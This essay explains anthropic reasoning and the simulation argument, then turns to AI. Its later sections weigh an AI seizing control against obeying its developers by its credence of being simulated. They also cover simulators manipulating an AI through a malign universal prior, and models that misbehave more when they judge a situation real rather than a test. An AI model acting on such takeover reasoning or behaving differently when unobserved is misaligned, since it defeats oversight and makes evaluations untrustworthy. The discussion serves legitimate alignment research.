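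Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, gives an archaeological version of the problem, in which researchers find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people, much like us, once lived. A philosopher who accepts SSA replies that the data must be wrong, since we would be unlikely to be born so late if so many people had come before us. Adelstein also defends the presumptuous philosopher directly, using an analogy with an enormous number of eggs, each of which would hatch into a particular person. Either all of them hatch or only a few million do. Someone who finds that she has hatched has strong evidence that they all did, and Adelstein thinks that existing is evidence of the same kind. The analogy will not persuade supporters of SSA, who deny that people who never exist are like eggs that never hatch.

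The archaeologists' case shows that extreme confidence about populations is not unique to SIA, so the presumptuous philosopher is only a weak reason to prefer SSA, though still a reason to hesitate over SIA. Carlsmith and Adelstein point out that nobody should be certain of SIA, and even modest doubt greatly reduces the philosopher's confidence. In the example with only E and S, someone who gave equal weight to SIA and to SSA with the narrower class, and averaged the results, would put the probability that she is simulated at about 75%.

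### Reference classes and future chance events

SSA also implies strange predictions about future events. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), Bostrom imagined that Adam and Eve are the only people so far and know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. They resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If no deer comes, Adam will have been one of the first two people among billions, which is extremely improbable under SSA. He should therefore be almost certain that a deer will come.

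Bostrom defended this conclusion, denying that it involves any strange causation and arguing that sound probabilistic reasoning will mislead some people in unusual circumstances. Adelstein answers that Adam has no good reason to expect a deer in the first place, whether or not he turns out to be wrong.

Adelstein argues that every alternative to SIA leads to conclusions like this one. No other rule has the initial preference for larger populations that lets SIA avoid the doomsday argument. A person using SIA can be very confident about how a past chance event turned out, but she still assigns future ones their ordinary odds.

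Bostrom tries to avoid both the philosopher's conclusion and Adam's by letting the reference class change with what you know. With the machine that creates one person on heads and a thousand on tails, your reference class is at first everyone who doesn't know their room number. Once you learn that you are in room 1, it shrinks to the people who know they are in room 1. This allows your credence in heads to be 1/2 both before and after you learn your room number.

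Carlsmith objects with a case in which the machine creates a thousand people either way. On heads, they all get red jackets. On tails, one gets a red jacket and the rest get blue. If you see that your jacket is red, you should be about 99.9% confident of heads. Bostrom wants this answer too, because otherwise no observation could favor one theory of a very large universe over another. But if your reference class contains only people who know that their jackets are red, your credence stays at 1/2. Bostrom could use a narrow class in one case and a wide one in the other, but then he would be choosing the class to fit the answer he wanted. For simulations, SSA alone therefore doesn't determine whether to use the first or second row of the table.

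### Infinite worlds

These calculations all assume finite populations. SIA assigns all your credence to worlds with infinitely many people who could be you, so you become certain that the universe is infinite without having observed it. SIA also cannot compare one infinite world with another. If the contents of E and S each repeat without end, both worlds contain infinitely many people who could be you, and the thousandfold advantage of S disappears.

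SSA can fail in the opposite direction. If only a finite number of people in an infinite reference class could be you, their share is zero, and SSA rules out the infinite world. If infinitely many could be you, the share has no definite value, though Bostrom's suggestion of counting within a growing sphere would give it a value. Counting people per unit of volume would also restore the advantage of S under SIA, but this would be a new rule, because SIA as defined uses total numbers.

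Adelstein accepts the certainty about infinity and also argues that SIA favors the existence of every possible person. Several independent views of reality might predict the same, including David Lewis's theory that all possible worlds are real. Adelstein also notes that if infinitely many people exist whether the Great Filter is early or late, SIA no longer favors a late one. This also removes Xu's preference of a trillion to one. Carlsmith is less comfortable with these results, but he observes that expected utility theory and population ethics have similar problems with infinities and remain useful in finite cases.

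### Thomas's argument from the expected ratio

Bostrom's argument makes you confident that you are simulated only if you are confident that most people like you are simulated. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, argues that you can do without the second belief if, assuming you are original, the expected ratio of simulated people to original ones is high. This ratio is an average weighted by probability, so it can be high even if the actual ratio is probably zero.

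In his example, if you are original, there is a 90% chance that no simulated people exist and a 10% chance that there are 100 for every original person. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Being original in a world with simulations gets one unit of probability, and being original in a world without them gets nine.
2. In a world with simulations, you are 100 times as likely to be simulated as original, so being simulated gets 100 units.
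3. The odds that you are simulated are therefore 100 to 10, which gives a credence of about 91%.

Thomas proves that, in general, these odds are at least as high as the expected ratio. They can be higher because the calculation may leave out other ways to be simulated. The proof assumes a finite population and relies on a principle like Bostrom's for dividing credence within a world. Thomas (2021) noted in an earlier version of *Simulation expectation* that this principle is generally much weaker than SSA.

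The argument also avoids Birch's objection that a simulated person has no good evidence about the real limits of computing. Thomas uses evidence about those limits only on the assumption that you are original, in which case the evidence is about the bottom level of reality.

Thomas needs a group of people whose shared situation captures nearly everything you know that bears on whether you are simulated, and he suggests people living on minor variants of 21st-century Earth. Externalists about evidence can object that you might know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless, while most simulations only make it look that way. If Thomas restricts the group to people in universes that really are vast and mostly lifeless, it will contain few simulated people. If he doesn't, your knowledge is further evidence that you aren't simulated. He replies, tentatively, that appearances already make it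 so likely that you are simulated that you may not know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless.

In the example with E and S, the expected ratio is 999c, where c is the probability of S given that you are original. Under SIA, c is 1/2 because each world contains one original history, so the odds that you are simulated are 499.5 to 1. Under SSA with the narrower class, c is only 1/1,001 because hardly anyone in S is original, so the odds are about even. Thomas's theorem holds in both cases. Adding more simulations to S raises the odds without limit under SIA. Under SSA, it also shrinks c, so the odds never exceed the even prior odds of S.

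Carlsmith replies to Thomas that c should shrink. Suppose you start out 99% confident that you are original and humanity will run no simulations, and 1% confident that you are original and humanity will run a million. You then accept that, if there are a million simulated histories, you are a million times as likely to be in one of them as in the original. You could keep the ratio between the first two possibilities at 99 to 1, which would make you 99.99% confident that you are simulated. Or you could cut the probability of the second possibility to one in 100 million, which would leave you about 1% confident that you are simulated and still 99% confident that there are no simulations. Both adjustments satisfy the constraint, but Carlsmith finds the second more attractive.

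Thomas can answer that ordinary evidence determines c. An original person would use what she knows about computers and human motives to estimate the chance that her descendants will run simulations, and it is hard to see why an argument about simulated people should change her estimate. For example, the decision to run the 999 simulations might depend on a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Cutting c to 1/1,001 would then mean that an original person should be 99.9% sure the coin will land against running them, which is the mistake Adam makes about the deer.

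This answer works against anyone who rejects such predictions, including Carlsmith when he defends SIA, but not against a supporter of SSA who is willing to accept them. If Adelstein is right that only SIA avoids these predictions, Thomas's premise about c is as controversial as SIA, even though SIA does not appear in his argument.

The premise also has a problem like that of the presumptuous philosopher. Carlsmith imagines that we are alone in a finite universe, the law forbids simulations, and an asteroid is about to kill us all. If forecasters still saw a one-in-a-billion chance that we would survive and run a billion billion simulations, the expected ratio would be a billion, so the premise implies we should be almost certain we are simulated. Carlsmith admits that cutting c is presumptuous too, but he thinks this certainty would be worse.

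### If we ran simulations ourselves

Bostrom wrote in 2006 that if we were about to switch on our own ancestor-simulations, this would be "very strong evidence against the first two propositions" and would leave only the third. Greene quotes this passage in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* and agrees, adding that simulators might shut down a simulated civilization at that point to save computing power.

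Thomas doubts that the news would make it more likely that we are simulated. It could do so only if simulated people were more likely than original ones to find themselves about to run simulations. Following Peter Lewis, he argues that the opposite may be true, because most simulations probably contain no simulations of their own. If an original world runs 100 simulated worlds and each of those runs 100 more, 99% of all worlds run none. Of the 101 worlds that do run simulations, 100 are themselves simulated. Learning that your world runs simulations should then lower your odds of being simulated from 10,100:1 to 100:1, which should still leave you very confident that you are simulated.

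The answer to this dispute depends on how many simulated civilizations also reach the point of running simulations. In the example with E and S, learning that your civilization is about to run simulations rules out E. If all 999 simulated histories reach the same point, your credence that you are simulated becomes 99.9%. This is a large increase under SSA with the narrower class, as Bostrom would expect, but a small one under SIA, where your credence was already 99.8%. If the simulators stop all but one of those histories earlier, one simulated civilization and one original one are in your position, so your credence should be 50%. In that case, the news barely changes your credence under SSA, but under SIA it is strong evidence that you are original.

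## Updateless reasoning and what an advanced AI should believe

In the example with worlds E and S, your credence that you are simulated is about 50% under SSA with the narrower reference class and 99.8% under SIA. Under the updateless approach, you ask which policy is best, given everyone whose choice matches yours, rather than whether you are simulated. You therefore don't need to choose between these figures.

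### One choice made in many histories

Wei Dai described the first version, now called updateless decision theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai imagined an AI that has a list of programs, any of which might describe its universe, and preferences about how each one runs. When the AI receives an input, it finds every place in those programs where its decision algorithm receives that input. It then returns the output with the best expected consequences across all those places. It never asks which place it occupies, and it doesn't revise the probabilities of the programs.

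Dai illustrated this with a fair coin tossed by a reliable predictor. On heads, the predictor asks the AI for $100. On tails, it pays the AI $10,000 if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. An AI that sees heads and updates on it will refuse, because paying would now only lose it $100. Dai's AI pays, because the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average. *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that, before the toss, the standard decision theories also recommend the policy of paying. Once the coin has landed heads, they recommend refusing.

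*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formally states a later version, in which the AI evaluates every complete plan for responding to inputs before it receives any. It then looks up what the best plan prescribes. The two versions agree when everyone concerned has the same evidence.

To apply this to E and S, suppose that the people in each history can invest in the far future or consume now, and that they make the same choice in every history. Investing yields 100 in an original history and 0 in a simulated one, perhaps because the simulation stops before the benefits arrive. Consuming yields 1 in any history. E and S each have a prior probability of 1/2.

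| Policy | Total in E | Total in S | Expected total | Expected average per history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50.05 |
| Consume | 1 | 1,000 | 500.5 | 1 |

In updateless reasoning, the choice depends on what you value instead of on an anthropic principle. You should consume if you care about the total over all histories and invest if you care about the average. A person who considers only her own history would consume under SIA and invest under SSA. Under SIA, her credence that her history is original is 2/1,001, so investing is worth about 0.2 to her and consuming is worth 1. Under SSA, her credence is 0.5005, so investing is worth 50.05.

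The reference class problem also reappears as a question about values. Armstrong shows that the wider the population someone averages over, the more they behave like a person using SIA. In the example, suppose that both worlds also contain people elsewhere whom the choice doesn't affect. If you include them in the average, and there are at least as many of them as there are people in 123 histories, consuming becomes the better policy.

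How a selfish person bets depends on how her selfishness is defined. She bets as if SIA were true if she values only her own body and assigns no value to worlds where it doesn't exist, but as if SSA were true if she also values whoever would have existed in her place. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept.

People in different histories are unlikely to be exact duplicates, so their choices may not match perfectly. Armstrong therefore extends the method to people who are similar, as long as they would make matching decisions if they all expected to. The result can depend on how many histories match. If your choice matches the choice made in the original histories and in k of the 999 simulated ones, consuming adds 1 + k/2 to the expected total, so it is better than investing only if k is above 198.

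### Large stakes and double counting

If investing yields 1,000,000 in an original history instead of 100, it is better both in total (1,000,000 to 500.5) and on average (500,500 to 1). A person using SIA should then invest even though she is 99.8% confident that she is simulated and that her own investment will achieve nothing.

A common error is to use SIA and then also count all the matching choices. Suppose that investing yields 700. SIA gives S a probability of 1,000/1,001, so someone who makes this error values consuming at about 999 (1,000/1,001 × 1,000) and investing at 700. She therefore consumes, but she should invest, because the correct expected total for consuming is 500.5. She has counted the large population of S twice, once in the probability of S and again in the consequences of her choice.

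The smallest payoff that makes investing worthwhile depends on both the principle and the choices counted:

| Principle | Counting only your own history | Counting all matching histories |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | about 2 | 500.5 |
| SIA | 500.5 | about 999 |

The two cells with 500.5 illustrate Armstrong's observation that a person who uses SSA and takes her copies' matching decisions into account generally acts like one who uses SIA and ignores them. You therefore can't tell from someone's choices alone which principle she accepts.

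### Whether this changes the subject

The updateless approach can seem to avoid the question. Someone who asks whether she is simulated wants to know a fact, and she may have no decision to make. It is also odd if the answer depends on whether she cares about total or average welfare.

Armstrong replies that the usual ways of defining a credence fail in these cases. If the example were repeated many times, with E and S occurring equally often, and everyone guessed "S", the guess would be right in half of the repetitions but for 1,000 of every 1,001 people. Both figures are long-run frequencies, so frequencies don't settle which credence is correct. Betting arguments don't settle it either, because the value of a bet depends on how much each person cares about the others who make it.

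Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) gives a case that supports Armstrong. Suppose a quantum coin toss determines whether anyone runs simulations. If only one outcome happens, a person who rejects SIA might think it about 50% likely that she is simulated. On the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes happen in separate branches, and nearly everyone across the two branches is simulated, so her credence should be much higher. Yet Bostrom notes that this may have no immediate practical implications from an impersonal point of view. In the example, the expected totals would still be 100 and 500.5.

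These cases show that you can often act well without a credence about who you are, but they don't show that the question has no answer. A supporter of SIA can insist that she was asking about the frequency among people. The updateless approach also still needs some beliefs, because it has to assign probabilities to E and S before counting the people in them.

### Simulations and the far future

The choice between investing and consuming resembles one that some altruists face, between improving the distant future and helping people and animals now. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, argues that simulations make helping now more important than it seems. Most simulations are probably short, so efforts to shape the far future achieve something only in original histories, while helping now also does good in simulated ones.

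Tomasik estimates how much more valuable far-future work is with the ratio T × D / (e + F), using these rough guesses:

- T, how much more it matters to influence a given amount of future experience than the same amount today, is 10,000.
- D, the discount because the far future is harder to influence, is 1/1,000.
- F, the share of advanced civilizations' computed experience that goes into simulating planets at our stage, is one in a million.
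- e, the amount of experience on Earth in the near term divided by the amount that an average civilization will later compute, is perhaps below 10^-30.

The ratio is then about 10^7 in favor of the far future. With no simulations, F would be 0 and the ratio would be at least 10^31, so on these guesses simulations lower the ratio by a factor of at least 10^24 without changing the conclusion. Since F can't exceed 1, far-future work would still be about ten times as valuable even if advanced civilizations computed nothing but planets like ours. Helping now is more valuable only if F is greater than T × D, so the conclusion depends on the guesses about T and D.

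Tomasik made the calculation once with SSA and once by counting all copies of the person choosing, and got the same ratio. The results match because both calculations take the number of simulations as given. In world S alone, consuming beats investing by ten to one whether you add or average across copies. The methods give different results only when you are uncertain between worlds with different populations.

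One defense of far-future work is that you might be an original rather than a simulation, in which case your influence would be astronomical. Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar's comparison with a man who thinks he is Napoleon. The man should act like Napoleon even if nearly everyone who thinks so is in a mental institution, because his actions matter a great deal if he is right. Tomasik answers that helping now may also have astronomical effects, since all your simulated copies help too.

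### An AI that might be simulated

An AI knows that it runs on a computer, but it may not know whether its developers and the world it hears about are simulated too. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered how this uncertainty could influence an AI's behavior, an influence he called "anthropic capture". As Habdank (2026) summarizes it in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, an AI with easily satisfied goals that thinks it may well be simulated might do whatever it expects its simulators to reward.

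The AI's goals must be modest for the same reason as in the case of the million-unit investment. Suppose that obeying its developers gives an AI 0.9 of what it wants if it is original and all of it if it is simulated, because the simulators reward obedience. Seizing control gives it everything it wants if it is original and nothing if it is simulated. Obeying is then better if its credence that it is simulated exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. But if the AI always wants more resources, and seizing control in an original world is worth 1,000,000 to it instead of 1, it will obey only if it is more than 99.9999% sure that it is simulated.

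In his 2024 paper, Bostrom places simulators in a larger group, the "cosmic host", whose preferences dominate reality at the largest scale. The host might also include distant civilizations, other superintelligences or a god. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, partly because we may be simulated and partly because the universe may be infinite, and he adds that SIA would make it more probable. He suggests that the host may have norms, and that a superintelligence would be better than we are at working out what they are and why it should respect them. Some of its reasons would be prudential, since the host could affect its interests, and others would be moral, like a guest's reasons for following house rules.

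Bostrom infers that we should build AI that is modest and cooperative toward such beings. The draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* presents these ideas as possibilities, and *What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that its assumptions about the motives of advanced AIs and aliens need better grounding. Even if an AI thought it was very likely simulated, it could infer little from that about what its simulators want. *The Simulation Argument* summarizes advice from the economist Robin Hanson, who concluded that people who might be simulated should, all else equal, care less about others and be more entertaining. Bostrom considers Hanson's points weak and partly outweighed by other considerations. He recommends doing much the same things whether or not we are simulated, although he thinks these questions may affect what a superintelligence chooses to do.

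### Christiano and the universal prior

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an idealized method of prediction that starts from the universal prior could lead an AI to expect interference from simulators. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes this prior as a weighting of all the programs that could have produced some data. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

Some short programs describe universes in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants of such a universe might want to influence other universes, including one where an AI uses the universal prior to make important decisions. They could try to make their own universe output exactly what the AI's camera records up to some crucial moment, followed by false data that leads the AI to do what they want. The AI would have to take the program describing their universe seriously because it is short and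 has predicted everything correctly so far.

In an exchange in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano argued that such an attempt could add few bits to the description. A civilization with only a 1% probability of making it would add about 7 bits, which reduces the description's weight by a factor of about a hundred. A critic objected that the civilization could not know which features of its universe the program reads out, so intelligence would give it no advantage over guessing. Christiano replied that it could control many features at once, and that it only needs to be easier for a program to pick out than an ordinary camera on Earth.

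*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes simulators who copy the AI's world and alter the copy just after important decisions. It quotes Dai's argument that a simulated copy need not take much longer to describe than the real planet. Both descriptions need laws of physics, starting conditions and a location, and the simulators evolve without further description. If each copy has about as much weight as the original, a trillion copies far outweigh it.

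The post revises its author's earlier view that if the universal prior gives simulators serious weight, we should too. It describes a flaw in the prior, which leaves out the fact that any predictor must run on some physical machine. Under the prior, being attached to a robot is therefore surprising, and simulators interested in decision makers would help to explain it. The argument also requires simulators with simple physics, great computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. The post's guess is that the prior is probably not dangerous in practice, and any AI that people could build would only approximate it.

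A commenter on the post suggested that an AI could defeat the simulators by choosing a policy of ignoring them, since they would then gain nothing from simulating it. Another replied that the AI needs a prior to model its situation before it can choose a policy, and that this prior may already be corrupted. This is a limit of the updateless approach, which an AI can use to decide how to act on its prior but not to check whether the prior is sound.

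### Pivotal moments

Simulators might take a special interest in turning points such as the creation of superintelligence. If so, an AI that finds itself at one may seem to have an extra reason to think it is simulated. In his FAQ, Bostrom considers a similar argument about exceptional people. If simulators run many partial simulations centered on famous individuals, a large share of all human experiences belongs to such people. He calls this reasoning "murky". In his 2005 reply to Weatherson, he allowed that evidence of this kind could exist but called it weak. Carlsmith also doubts the inference.

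The argument depends on how often simulations contain pivotal moments, compared with original histories. If all 999 simulated histories in S are complete, each has the same turning points as the original, and reaching one is no evidence about whether you are simulated. Suppose instead that one person in a million is at a turning point in an original history, but one person in a thousand is at one in S, because S contains many partial simulations of turning points. For simplicity, assume the total population of S stays the same. If you are at a turning point, your credence that you are simulated then rises from about 50% to 99.9% under SSA with the narrower class, and from 99.8% to 99.9998% under SIA.

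These large effects come entirely from assuming that simulators produce turning points a thousand times as often, and nobody has direct evidence for that assumption. Tomasik gives a reason to expect something like it, since the period just before a civilization colonizes space strongly affects its future and would interest researchers. But he notes that simulating a planet-sized computer would probably take a computer at least that large. Simulators might therefore often stop before a superintelligence uses that much computing power. In that case, people on the eve of superintelligence would be more likely to be simulated than people in general, while a superintelligence that had been running for centuries would have evidence that it is original.

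### A test is not a simulated world

Current models sometimes conclude that a task is a test, and this can change what they do. Habdank cites stress tests of 16 models in which researchers told Claude to first judge whether its situation was a test. Claude misbehaved more when it judged the situation real than when it judged it a test. This comparison alone doesn't prove that believing it was a test made Claude behave better. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found stronger evidence in anti-scheming experiments, where awareness of being evaluated causally reduced covert actions.

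A model that recognizes a test believes that its developers made up a company, an email or a set of files. It can believe this without doubting that the developers exist or that the Earth is more than a few years old. An implausible email suggests a test, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the developers are themselves simulated, because simulated and unsimulated developers would write similar tests.

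An apparent turning point is likewise better evidence of a test than of a real turning point. Developers deliberately give models chances to disable oversight or copy themselves, and such chances may be far more common in evaluations than in ordinary use. If a model knows that 99 of every 100 such situations are tests, and has no other evidence about its own, it should be 99% confident that it is being tested. It need not settle whether SSA or SIA is right, because the numbers of tests and real cases are given.

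Habdank wants to extend the effect of test awareness to the whole world. His "Simulation Theology" would give an AI the belief that our universe is a simulation whose operator uses human lives as training data. The AI would also believe that the operator sees everything, has no use for the AI's own experience, and would end the simulation, and the AI with it, if humanity stopped producing valuable data. An AI that believed this would have a reason to protect people even when no human was watching. Habdank presents the tenets as postulates chosen for their effect on behavior, and proposes experiments to test whether they work.

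Bostrom's argument supports at most the first of these tenets, that the world may be simulated. It gives no reason to think that the simulators value human lives but not the AI's. An AI capable of assessing the argument could notice this, and Habdank acknowledges that a model might act in line with the worldview without believing it. The experiments on test awareness don't settle whether the proposal would work, because they studied models that suspected a particular task was a test, not models that doubted the world was real.
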